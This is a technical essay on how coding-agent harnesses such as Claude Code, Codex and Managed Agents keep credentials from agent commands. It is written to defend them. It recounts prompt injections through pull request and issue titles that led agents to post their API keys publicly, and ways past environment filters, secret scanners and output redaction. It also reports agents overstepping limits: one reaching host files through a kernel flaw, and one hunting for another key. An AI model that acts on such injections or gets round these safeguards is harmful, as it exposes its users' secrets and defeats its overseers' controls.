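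This happened even in Vaughan's guides, which address this very problem. For secure everyday development, the April 2026 guide recommended the `all` baseline, the name filter and nine further exclusions. These exclusions covered several cloud providers and any name containing PASSWORD, such as `PGPASSWORD`, but not `DATABASE_URL`. In July, Vaughan recommended a longer list that named `DATABASE_URL` and `REDIS_URL`, the address of another kind of database. A project that relied on that list but called its database address `PRIMARY_DB` would still have passed the password on. The July configuration avoids this by also switching to the `core` baseline, which leaves almost nothing for the exclusions to remove.

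Designers can adjust the patterns, but fixing one kind of error tends to produce the other. A filter that removes every name containing `TOKEN` also removes `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, which a filter for names ending in `_TOKEN` would keep. Vaughan describes a patch, proposed for Codex's snapshots in July 2026, that took the narrower approach and matched names ending in `_TOKEN`, `_SECRET`, `_PASSWORD` or `_API_KEY`. None of these endings fits `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` or `PGPASSWORD`, so the patch had to list both by name.

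Some credentials are in variables whose names no sensible pattern would catch, so someone has to know about these variables and list them by name. Third-party code on docs.rs, which hosts documentation for the Rust language, closely resembles the filter in Claude Code and removes a variable called `ALL_INPUTS`. According to a comment in the code, this variable contains the Anthropic API key along with the other inputs to an automated job on GitHub.

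False alarms were a nuisance before coding agents. In 2023, goodspark described in *Do not spam logs about skipped env var redactions* adding the pattern `*KEY*` to the list of values that the build service Buildkite should hide in its logs. The pattern also matched `BUILDKITE_SSH_KEYSCAN`, which can only be true or false, and the logs filled with warnings about it. That filter hid text in logs rather than withholding variables, but the complaint about having to keep adjusting the patterns applies to both kinds of filter.

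An allowlist avoids the guessing but needs to cover every tool that a project uses. Bernstein's list has entries for Python and Node but not `JAVA_HOME`, which many Java builds use to find their compiler. Someone can work out the necessary variables once for a build server that runs the same job every day, but a developer on a laptop may switch between several languages in an afternoon.

Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference* describes both approaches in one tool. By default, Assay removes environment variables whose names match its patterns. The reference rates this as medium security, suitable for development and trusted code. It rates strict mode as high security and recommends it for automated builds and untrusted code. This division is reasonable if the code really is trusted, but that is harder to judge with a coding agent, which may install an unfamiliar package halfway through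 a task on the developer's own project.

### What Claude Code removes

Claude Code has two ways to withhold credentials, and both must be set up first. The first is an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`. According to Anthropic, setting it strips credentials from every process that Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not. It also prevents other settings from turning off the sandbox's file restrictions.

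Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that a settings file can add a variable or change its value, but can't delete one. A developer can set the value to an empty string, which commands then inherit. A key placed in the `env` part of a settings file becomes part of Claude Code's own environment, where commands can inherit it like any other variable.

The second method is `sandbox.credentials`, a list of files and environment variables to protect from sandboxed commands. Each entry has a mode. In deny mode, Claude Code unsets a listed variable before each sandboxed command, and the operating system stops the command from reading a listed file. Mask mode substitutes a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox supplies the real value. Anthropic's example withholds `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `NPM_TOKEN` and blocks the Amazon credentials file and the folder of SSH keys.

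This control is much more useful because it covers files as well as variables. If it removed only the `GITHUB_TOKEN` variable, a command could still look for the same token in the file where a command-line tool saved it. A company, a user and a project can each add deny entries, and none can remove an entry that another has added.

But the list starts empty and the sandbox is off by default. If a developer turns the sandbox on and does nothing else, commands can still read almost the whole disk, including the usual credential files. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An administrator can configure Claude Code not to start in that case.

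Even a complete list leaves some routes open, because `sandbox.credentials` applies only to sandboxed shell commands. Claude's built-in file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox and follows separate permission rules. An entry for `~/.aws/credentials` stops a shell command from printing the file, but the model may still be able to read it with the file-reading tool. A permission rule that denies reading the file closes this gap, and Claude Code applies such rules to sandboxed commands as well. Hooks also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do local tool servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools.

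When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox, where deny entries don't apply. In the ordinary interactive mode, the user sees a prompt labelled as unsandboxed, but if they have already approved that kind of command, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` disables these retries.

### Tools that stop working

Developers lose time when filtering removes a credential that a tool needs. Vaughan describes an issue reported to the Codex project about tools that relied on `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN`, a token for the error-tracking service Sentry. Codex removed the tokens before applying any of the user's own rules. The tools then failed with authentication errors that did not indicate that Codex had removed the tokens.

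A developer who sees this error will suspect that the token has expired or lacks permission. An agent may do something worse and look for another key, as the one at PocketOS did. As far as anyone has reported, no filter caused the PocketOS error, but a filter that silently removes tokens can cause the same kind of error.

Harnesses could easily fix part of this by including the names of removed variables in the command's result, since those names are rarely secret. Claude Code's sandbox does something similar when it blocks a network connection. It includes the blocked host's name in the result, so both the model and the user can see what happened.

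Without such a message, developers have to compare the variables in their own shell with those the agent's commands receive. Vaughan suggests having Codex run a command that prints the environment. This works, but the output includes the variables' values, and Codex sends it to the model provider, so a developer looking for one missing token may send several others. Printing only the variable names is enough to find the problem.

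Once developers find the cause, they add an exception, but the obvious one in Codex is broad. The `ignore_default_excludes` setting applies to the whole KEY, SECRET and TOKEN filter, so turning the filter off to keep a Sentry token also keeps the GitHub token, the Amazon key and everything else it would have removed. An allowlist can narrow this again, but only if it starts from the right baseline. Vaughan's recipe for passing on a Sentry token turns off the name filter, allows the token by name, and starts from the core set. Given the order of steps in agcodex's code, this would fail with another authentication error, because the core set doesn't include the Sentry token and the allowlist therefore has no token to keep. Starting from `all` would work, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that the allowlist is generally used with that baseline.

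Filtering can also prevent faults. In March 2026 a user of Hermes Agent, another open-source agent, reported that its terminal tool passed its whole environment to every program it ran, including the variable that held the address Hermes used for its model provider. Other command-line programs read the same variable, sent their requests to the wrong service and failed. The user got one working again by unsetting the variable for that command.

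An exception in the shell's policy also applies to more commands than the developer may intend. If a developer allows the Sentry token so that one tool can use it, the test suite inherits it as well. Codex offers a narrower option for tool servers, letting the user name the variables to forward in each server's configuration, as OpenAI's sample shows. The Sentry server can then have its token without the shell's commands inheriting it. If the server runs on the same machine under the same user account, though, a command may still be able to read the token from the server's environment file.

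## What filtering leaves within reach: the disclosures of April to November 2026

A credential filter leaves the harness's own copies of the keys in place, and there may be more in files, in the command lines of running programs and in the output of earlier commands. Between April and November 2026, researchers published attacks that got past filters and other defences, as well as two large counts of credentials that had leaked through output and saved files.

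### The copies that remain

Any command running under the same user account can usually read the harness's starting variables, and every command can read a token that a developer exempts from the filter. A password that a script passes as a command-line argument is even less private, because Linux by default shows a program's arguments to every account on the machine. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77 that passed credentials through command-line arguments, process parameters or web addresses. Some harnesses also log the arguments of the programs they start, which creates another copy of any credential in them.

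A credential written to a file can remain there long after the command has finished. One of the skills wrote a private key for signing Mac software, in plain text, to the folder for temporary files, which most Unix systems let every account read. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stores its own login session in `.claude.json` in the user's home folder and keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files. A developer who blocks access to `.claude.json` could easily forget the backups.

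The harness can also send files out without running a command. Sonar reports that a researcher caught xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. A test key and a database password in a `.env` file appeared unaltered in the traffic. Filtering the variables that commands inherit would not have prevented this, because the credentials were in a file and Grok Build itself uploaded it.

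### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed a prompt injection attack on three agents that run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked on the attack with Guan. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists the agents as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

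Projects use these agents to review pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and handle issues (bug reports and other requests). On most public projects, a stranger can open either. The agent then reads the stranger's text during a job that may have access to the project's credentials.

Guan called the attack Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. This attack needs no server because the attacker writes instructions in a title or comment and GitHub serves as the channel, as Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains. The stolen credentials can come back in a comment or a commit, according to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*.

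Anthropic's agent posted its API key as a comment after Guan put an instruction in a pull request's title. For Google's agent, the researchers put the injection in an issue's title and followed it with more insistent instructions. According to Guan's account, republished by ThreatCluster, the agent then posted its full Gemini API key where anyone could read it.

Both agents relied on the model's training and on their prompts to resist such attacks. Copilot Agent had those defences too, and GitHub had added environment filtering, a secret scanner and a network firewall around the running program, but Guan got past all three additions.

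All three have limits an attacker could use. Environment filtering leaves the harness's own copy of the credentials in place. A scanner looks for recognisable text, so it can miss a key in another encoding. The firewall has to let the agent reach GitHub to upload its work, and this attack sent the credentials out through GitHub too.

The attack doesn't work on every project that uses these agents. According to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, a contributor's own copy of the project. This protects projects that use the ordinary pull-request trigger. It doesn't cover jobs that respond to issues, which run with the project's own access, and the attack on Gemini came through an issue.

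In documentation quoted by a news report that ThreatCluster republished, Anthropic warned that its action was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and was only for trusted pull requests. It recommended that a maintainer approve each outside contribution before the agent runs. This is sensible advice, but a maintainer who reviews only the code could miss an attack in the pull request's title.

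All three vendors paid Guan's team a bounty; Google's was $1,337. None of them published an advisory or issued a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. Security tools use CVEs to warn people who run affected versions, so a project with an old version of one of these agents would have had to learn of the problem from the news. A CVE would be useful even if no update could make a model immune to prompt injection, because a vendor can change which credentials the agent's commands can reach, and users would need to know which version made that change.

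### Code that runs before the restrictions

Filters and sandboxes restrict only what runs after they are in place. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google had fixed a flaw rated 10.0, the maximum severity score, in its command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI. Novee Security, which reported the flaw, said an outsider could have used it to run commands on the host machine before the agent's sandbox started.

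According to Google's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, the flaw arose because Gemini CLI, when run in an automated job, trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings and environment variables from there. If the folder contained a stranger's contribution, the stranger could choose those settings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, locates the fault in the code that launches the container, which used text from a project's `.env` file in a system command without first making it safe. A credential filter doesn't help here because it acts on variables leaving the harness, and the attacker's variables were entering it.

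Google's fix makes the owner of an automated job decide explicitly whether to trust the folder. It also tightens the checks on which tools the agent may use. Google warned that the change could break existing jobs, which may be why Gemini CLI had trusted folders automatically. The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2026-12537, on 24 June, after Google had fixed it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) credits Elad Meged of Novee and Devansh Batham, and on that date it listed no known exploitation.

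Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub jobs, had a similar flaw. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, versions before 1.0.74 fetched the code from a stranger's pull request and enabled every tool server in that code's configuration file. Rapid7 explains that an attacker could use this to run code and take the job's API keys and tokens. Anthropic's fix restores the configuration from the project's own branch before Claude Code starts, so a stranger's proposed settings have no effect until someone accepts them into the project.

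RyotaK, a security researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found another attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that it could have let an attacker take over a vulnerable public repository by opening a single issue. Anthropic used the same set-up in the action's own repository, so a successful attack there could have passed malicious code to every project that used the action. RyotaK reported the main flaw in January. Anthropic fixed it within four days and made further changes during the spring.

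These repairs limit who can configure or start the agent. They don't change what a command can read once the agent is running, so if the model follows an injected instruction, a command it runs could still read a key from the harness's memory or from a file.

### Repairs to processes and files

Engineers can close several of these routes without moving the harness to another machine.

| Repair | What it protects | What a command may still reach |
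|---|---|---|
| Separate user account for commands | The harness's memory, starting variables and owner-only files | Command-line arguments, and files that both accounts can read |
| Separate process-ID namespace | The memory, variables and arguments of processes outside it | Every file the command can open |
| Harness that refuses inspection | The harness's memory and starting variables | Files, arguments, and copies in other processes |
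| Denied file reads | The files on the list | Copies in files that are not on the list |
| Redacted output | Recognised credentials, before they enter the conversation and logs | The credential itself, which the command can encode or send elsewhere |

Commands that run under a separate user account fail the kernel's check for matching user IDs and can't open credential files that only the harness's account may read.

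The arrangement takes care to set up. The harness and the commands both edit the project's files, so they must share them. If a command can change a settings file or script that the harness later uses, it can run its own code under the harness's account. A command that can become root, as in many container images, can switch to the harness's account directly.

A separate process-ID namespace works only with a new process listing, because the old one would still show every process and its files. The namespace hides arguments, which a separate account does not, but it does not protect files on disk. The two repairs work well together.

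A harness can also switch off its "dumpable" attribute, as ssh-agent does. This takes a single system call and is probably the easiest of the repairs. But it protects only the process that makes the call, so a wrapper script that launches the harness, for example, may hold the same key without protection.

Rules that deny reads are meant to keep the agent out of files that hold credentials. Anthropic's example settings for Claude Code block reads of `.env`, its variants and a folder called `secrets`. Knostic recommends similar rules but says they are not guaranteed to work, and suggests moving `.env` files out of the project. A list of forbidden files can be incomplete, just like a list of forbidden variable names, and it can also block legitimate work. If the tests need the database password in `.env`, they will fail until the developer gives them a different one, preferably for a database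 that contains nothing valuable.

Some commands need a credential, as git does to upload code to a private repository. Other commands running under the same account can usually read whatever git can read. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the credential on another machine, but none of the repairs in the table removes the need for the credential.

### What skills print

Chen and colleagues measured how often credentials leak through ordinary output. They drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a public marketplace with 170,226 skills. They then searched the sample for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 skills to test.

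The researchers ran each of these skills in its own container under Claude Code, with fake credentials in environment variables, in settings files and, where a skill's documentation called for them, in arguments. Each skill's credentials carried a unique marker so that the researchers could trace them in network traffic, unexpected files and anything the skill printed. They ran each skill three times on its advertised task and three times with a prompt injection in material that the skill processed.

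Of these skills, 1,427 showed signs of a leak. Three of the researchers reviewed them all by hand and judged 907 to be harmless, 437 to be vulnerable through carelessness and 83 to be malicious.

Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 352 (80.5%) exposed information in logs, debugging output or responses from services. Developers often print a value to check it while writing a script, then forget to remove the line before publishing. One skill for Google Workspace printed both of the user's login tokens. This would be a minor lapse on the developer's own screen, but when an agent runs the skill, the tokens enter the model's context, and an attacker can use a later prompt injection to request them.

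The 80.5% applies only to vulnerable skills, and the 352 are about 2% of the whole sample. The true share is probably higher, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and didn't follow a credential that a script copied from one variable to another. Each test run also stopped after two minutes, so it could miss anything a skill did later.

Chen and colleagues also report that 466 of the 520 vulnerable or malicious skills leak credentials during normal use, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. They classed 237 skills as vulnerable because of the runs with a prompt injection, and those skills leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, so at most 283 skills can have leaked repeatedly without an attack. That is still a lot, but a developer who installs one of the other 237 mainly has to worry about what the skill reads.

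Filtering would have kept some of the fake credentials from these scripts. It would also have broken many of the skills, because a skill that fetches data from a paid service needs that service's key. A developer who wants to use the skill will exempt the key from the filter, and the script can then print it.

### Why redaction misses a re-encoded value

Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from printed output before it reaches the model. A harness can search for exact values or for patterns. If it has filtered out `GITHUB_TOKEN`, it has the token's value and can search all later output for it. But it may never have held the database password stored in a project file, and that password has no fixed format to search for.

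Both methods compare text, and a command can write the same value as different text. Base64, a common way of representing data as plain characters, turns every three bytes into four characters of six bits each, so `key` becomes `a2V5`. A search for `key` won't find this, but anyone can easily convert it back.

Adding `a2V5` to the search doesn't solve the problem, because base64 encodes bytes in groups of three and the grouping depends on where the word begins. With a single space in front of it, `key` becomes `IGtleQ==`, which does not contain `a2V5`. A value can begin at any of the three positions in a group, so a harness could search for three base64 versions of each credential and do the same for other common encodings. But a command can apply any reversible change to the text, including a made-up one, or print half of the value now and the other half later.

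The harness could instead hide every long string that looks random, but this would also hide commit identifiers and checksums, which an agent often needs.

Redaction therefore works much better against accidents than against attackers. The Google Workspace skill printed its tokens unchanged, so a harness that knew the tokens, or recognised their format, could have removed them. An attacker who can choose the command can encode the credential before printing it, or send it over the network without printing anything.

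### Passwords saved with "don't ask again"

When a command contains a credential, Claude Code's "don't ask again" option saves both in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database and approves a command that includes the password from the project's configuration.

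A filter on inherited variables doesn't apply to a password that the model has written into the command. The filter may lead the model to do this more often. If a filter removes `PGPASSWORD` and the database refuses the connection, the model can find the password in a file and type it into the next command.

Apiiro counted how many of these passwords had become public. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) describes the method. From 1 to 3 November 2026, Apiiro searched public code on GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the settings file. It counted a value as a real secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys, or if it appeared with the address of a publicly reachable server. By this definition, 1,122 of the files contained 1,379 secrets. (The figure of 1,122 secrets that InfoQ gives is the number of files.)

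Older versions of the files, shared settings and saved transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The current copies of the local settings file contained 379 database passwords, the largest group, as well as 225 keys and tokens for Supabase (a hosted database service), 43 logins for public servers and 23 Amazon keys.

Apiiro did not try any of the credentials, so nobody knows how many still worked. One company it notified confirmed that its key still worked. Apiiro sells security products and benefits from reporting a large number, but its definition is fairly strict, and it probably missed passwords for servers whose addresses weren't in the same command.

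Only about 1.1% of the local settings files contained a secret. The AI security company Lakera had found a much higher rate in packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, where 33 of 428 settings files (about one in 13) contained live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). The length of the files may explain part of the difference. Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Each saved approval makes the file longer, so people who have used Claude Code heavily on a project are the most likely to have a secret in its settings file.

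Claude Code tries to keep the file private by configuring git to ignore it when it first writes the file in a repository. This setting applies only on that computer, so it doesn't help if someone copies the project to another machine. It also has no effect on a file that git already tracks.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued in a reply on Hacker News that people must have created and committed these files by hand, since Claude Code ignores the ones it creates (quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys*, 2026). However, in 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file. A user may have told Claude to commit everything in the folder, but Claude could still have left the file out. According to KIberblick, Claude Code's instructions for commits warn about `.env` and `credentials.json`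 but don't mention its own settings file.

Cherny also recommended auto mode, which relies much less on saved approvals. When a reader pointed out that the same thing can happen if auto mode asks about a sensitive command, Cherny answered "good catch". Anthropic planned to try a basic scan for secrets but gave no date. Users had reported the problem in August 2025, and a bot closed their report in January after 60 days without activity. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full command in a project file by default, so other developers have evidently found ways to avoid the problem.

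Cherny also suggested turning on secret scanning, which services such as GitHub offer. Apiiro tested two popular scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907 and missed 215, and only 300 files were flagged by both. Scanners look mainly for known key formats, so they can miss a database password in the middle of a command.

Deleting the file doesn't undo the leak, because git keeps old versions and other people may have copied the project. Apiiro found 211 forks that still contained the same secrets as the originals. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Apiiro therefore advises owners to replace every credential the file has ever contained, and only then clean up the repository.

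To prevent new leaks, KIberblick suggests approving a general pattern, such as any command that begins with `npm run`, or referring to a password by its variable name. With the variable name, Claude Code saves `$DB_URL` instead of the password, but the command works only if the filter lets `DB_URL` through.

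## Taking the agent program out of the container, April 2026

Even after repairs, a machine that runs both the harness and the agent's commands still holds copies of keys where a command might find them. Engineers can put the harness's copies out of reach by running the harness somewhere else. Anthropic did this in Claude Managed Agents, released as a public beta in April 2026. The earlier version kept the harness, sandbox and session log in one container, and this one separates them. A command in the sandbox can't search the harness's memory, environment variables or files, because the harness isn't there.

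### The calls between the parts

The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, which Anthropic writes as `execute(name, input) → string`. To run a project's tests, the harness sends the name `bash` and the input `pytest`, and gets the output back as text. The call has the same form whether the sandbox is a container, a phone or, in Anthropic's example, a Pokémon emulator.

A second call, `provision({resources})`, creates a sandbox from a standard recipe, with any files and repositories the customer has attached. If a container dies during a command, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. If Claude decides to try again, the harness provisions a new container.

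The harness can fail too. As it works, it writes each event to the session log with `emitEvent`, and it keeps no other state that it would need to recover. After a crash, Anthropic's system starts a new harness with `wake(sessionId)`. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession` and continues from the last event.

The credentials move much less than the data does:

| Step | Where the credentials are |
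|---|---|
| The customer stores tokens for outside services | In a vault, which never returns them through the API |
| The customer creates a session and attaches a repository | The customer sends the repository token to Anthropic with the request |
| `provision` creates the sandbox | Anthropic uses the repository token to copy the project into the sandbox |
| `execute` runs a command | Service tokens stay in the vault, and the command can read only what is in the sandbox |
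| Claude uses an outside service | A proxy takes the token from the vault and adds it to the request |
| `wake` replaces a failed harness | The new harness receives the log but no service tokens |

Anthropic says the harness "is never made aware of any credentials". This presumably refers to the customer's tokens, since something still has to authenticate the requests to Claude. Anthropic doesn't describe how that authentication works.

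The text `execute` returns can still carry a prompt injection or a printed password to Claude and into the session log, which outlasts the container. *Managed Agents*, a tools reference file Anthropic wrote for developers around the launch, tells them not to put API keys in prompts because the keys would stay in the session's history.

### Two ways to supply access

Anthropic either bundles a credential with the resource it opens or keeps it in a vault outside the sandbox. For code repositories, it bundles the credential. The customer supplies a token with each repository, and Anthropic uses the token to clone (copy) the repository while setting up the sandbox. Anthropic then wires the token "into the local git remote", the saved address that git uses to fetch and upload code, so the agent can run `git pull` and `git push` without logging in.

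The vault holds tokens for services such as Slack or Notion. Claude reaches these services through tool servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The customer names one or more vaults when creating a session. When Claude calls one of these tools, the call goes to a dedicated proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy finds the credential that matches the server's address, makes the request and returns the result.

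Keeping the credential in one place also makes it easier to replace. A new key in an environment variable doesn't reach a command already running. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, Managed Agents periodically looks up vault credentials again during a session, so a replacement or deletion takes effect without a restart. OpenAI now documents a similar vault for its hosted agents.

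At launch, the vault worked only with MCP servers. A developer who wanted the agent to run Amazon's command-line tool in the sandbox had no supported way to give it a key. Anthropic has since added placeholders that a proxy replaces with real keys, but at the time it suggested using a custom tool, where Claude outputs a request, the session pauses, and the customer's application makes the call with a credential it already holds. This keeps the key out of the sandbox, but the application then has to check what Claude asks for. Pluto Security, a company that examined the beta in April, points out that a prompt injection could lead the agent to send harmful input to the application, which would act on it with its own privileges.

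Customers of Managed Agents also had to make sure that each session used the right person's credentials. Vaults belong to a workspace, which several people may share. hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each store a Notion token. If Bob starts a session with Alice's vault, the agent reads and edits Notion with Alice's permissions, even though Bob never sees her token. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the proxy in the role of the compiler. hi120ki's remedy is to keep ordinary users out of Anthropic's console and give them a separate interface that always selects their own vault.

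### Can a command read the repository token?

Anthropic's phrase about the git remote is worrying if taken literally. Git normally stores a remote's address in `.git/config`, a plain-text file in the project folder, and developers sometimes put a token in the address to avoid logging in repeatedly. If Anthropic did the same, any command in the sandbox that could use git could probably also read the token. File permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent's commands ran as root, according to Pluto.

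Anthropic's post says git works "without the agent ever handling the token itself", which leaves open whether a command could read the token. The post also says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox. Both statements can be true only if the git remote contains something other than the usable token.

*Managed Agents*, the companion reference file on environments and resources, says more explicitly that the repository token never enters the container. Git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox, so code in the container "cannot read or exfiltrate it". The file is part of a set of instructions that, according to Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, comes with Claude Code to help it write programs for Anthropic's services. Anthropic also uses a git proxy in the web version of Claude Code.

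Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), published in June, says that repository tokens are in a vault and that a proxy fetches and decrypts them on demand. The reference file differs slightly, treating the repository token as part of the session's resources and keeping the vault for MCP credentials, but both put the token outside the sandbox. Anthropic's customer documentation, *Accessing GitHub*, says that Anthropic uses the token for cloning and pushing and that the API never returns it, but doesn't say where the token is during a session.

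The two independent examinations don't settle it either. hi120ki, working from Anthropic's post and documentation, wrote that Anthropic embeds the token in the local remote and also that the sandbox has no tokens in its file system. Those statements contradict each other if the remote is an ordinary one. Pluto ran commands inside a sandbox and confirmed much of the design, but doesn't report attaching a repository and looking for its token.

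The explicit account is probably correct, since it describes a specific mechanism and the June article broadly agrees with it, but it is still the vendor's description of its own product. A customer could check it by attaching a test repository, using a token that gives access to nothing else, and running a command inside the sandbox to show the remote's address. The customer should be able to revoke the token afterwards, because the session log will record whatever the command prints.

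Even if no command can read the token, the agent can still use it to push code if the token's permissions allow that. Anthropic advises customers to give each token the minimum permissions needed. A token with read-only access to the repository is enough for an agent that reviews code.

### What Pluto found in the sandbox

Pluto did find one credential among the sandbox's environment variables, a signed token that the sandbox used to identify itself to the proxy that all internet traffic had to pass through. Any process could read the token. It was valid for four hours and contained the customer's organisation ID, the session ID and a list of the hosts the sandbox could contact.

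When Pluto tried the token from another container, the proxy rejected it. A thief who copied it out would therefore gain little access, whereas in Anthropic's first design a thief could start new sessions with stolen tokens. But the list of hosts, which included six Anthropic hosts besides the one Pluto had allowed, would show an attacker where the sandbox could send data. Pluto suggests using a token with no readable contents, which would identify the sandbox just as well.

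The vault's credentials were not in the sandbox. Pluto considers this the strongest security property of Managed Agents, and says it leaves an attacker with misusing the tools the agent already has. Credentials that the customer put outside the vault did not get this protection. The agent could see attached files and its standing instructions, so a database password in an attached `.env` file would be as exposed as before.

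The defaults were also permissive. The quick-start set-up turned on all eight built-in tools, ran them without asking for approval, and let the sandbox contact nearly any address on the internet. Only MCP tools required approval by default. A customer who started from that set-up had well-protected service tokens but little to stop a command from sending the project's files out of the sandbox.

### Claude Cowork and the keychain

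Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows that an engineer can keep credentials away from commands without moving the harness. The first version ran both the harness and the commands in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the computer, one the user had chosen and one for Claude's settings.

The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, in the keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. Anthropic gave the virtual machine a session token with a narrower scope than the user's own, and could revoke it without logging the user out. A command that searched the harness's memory might have found the session token, but not the user's login.

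Anthropic saw another advantage in keeping Cowork's harness inside the virtual machine. No process outside the machine had the authority to let a command out, whereas Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox.

The harness later moved out anyway, because Cowork depended on the virtual machine starting. If the machine failed to start, Claude couldn't tell the user what was wrong. With the harness running directly on the user's computer, Claude can still reply and help find the fault. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the tools for files and web pages also keep working, and only commands report that the workspace is unavailable.

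Anthropic judged that the move had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still applies its file and network controls to any code the agent runs. For shell commands, this is a good argument, because a test script or malicious package runs in the same place as before, and the harness is no longer there for it to search.

The argument is weaker for the agent's other tools. The agent now reads and writes files, fetches web pages and runs local tool servers on the user's computer. Cowork's permission system restricts these tools to the connected folders and enforces the organisation's network rules, so a mistake in that system could expose files that the virtual machine used to hide. The change also loses some of the advantage Anthropic saw in the first version, because a program outside the virtual machine again decides what the agent may do. Anthropic hasn't published a test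 comparing the two arrangements.

The virtual machine has also failed to contain commands. According to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, researchers at Accomplish AI reported in July 2026 that an agent in a local Cowork session had used a Linux kernel flaw to reach files across the host Mac, where it could have read SSH keys and cloud credentials. The researchers advised sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine, instead of the whole disk. Their report shows that the protection depends on what the host shares as well as where the harness runs, though it doesn't show that moving the harness caused the problem.

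Cowork now runs in Anthropic's cloud by default, where the harness and the commands again share one temporary sandbox. The protection therefore comes entirely from keeping valuable credentials out of that sandbox. The only credentials in it are session tokens that expire within hours. Tokens for connected services never enter it, because Anthropic's servers make those calls.

### New boundaries and blind spots

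Anthropic's engineers have to run the vault and its proxy, as well as handle the requests that replace direct file edits. Someone also has to decide which sessions may use which credentials. In hi120ki's example of Alice and Bob, that decision is wrong, and even a perfectly sealed sandbox would not prevent the mistake.

Separation also makes it easier to connect the agent to a customer's private network. When the harness was designed on the assumption that everything it needed was beside it, customers had to link their network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Anthropic now lets them run only the sandbox in their own network, so the agent's code and files stay there while Anthropic runs the harness.

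Administrators found local tool servers harder to audit inside Cowork's virtual machine, updates to the virtual machine could break software the servers relied on, and some servers needed to connect to a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic moved the servers to the host and now treats them like any other software a user installs. This solves those problems, but the virtual machine no longer confines a malicious tool server. Companies can turn local servers off on the computers they manage.

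Many companies install endpoint detection software on staff computers to watch for suspicious behaviour. This software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to be a single program, so a command could search the connected folder for passwords without being detected. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. The software can't monitor commands in the cloud version either, because they don't run on the company's computers.

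Managed Agents has a similar limitation. Its session log records each command and its output, which helps in investigating an incident. But if a command installs a malicious package, the log may show only a successful installation. hi120ki notes that customers can't add their own software to record which files the package opened or which processes it started, because the sandbox is on Anthropic's infrastructure.

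### Faster first responses

Time to first token is the delay between a session accepting work and the model producing the first piece of its response. Anthropic reports that the median fell by roughly 60% and that the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Anthropic doesn't give the times in seconds, so a customer can't tell how long the waits were.

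The improvement comes from no longer making every session wait for a container. Claude can start as soon as the harness has read the log. According to the June article, the sandbox starts in parallel, and sessions that never run a tool skip it. Sessions with a repository attached may have gained less at first because, according to the launch-era reference file, they aren't created until every file and repository is in place.

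These figures don't measure how well the design protects credentials. Anthropic could have moved the harness out, copied every token into the sandbox's environment variables, and seen much the same improvement. A vault can slow an agent down, because the proxy has to fetch a credential before making a request. The timing also stops at the model's first token, before the agent has run any command that could steal a key. Pluto's search of the sandbox is much more relevant evidence, although it covers only the April beta and doesn't test the repository token.

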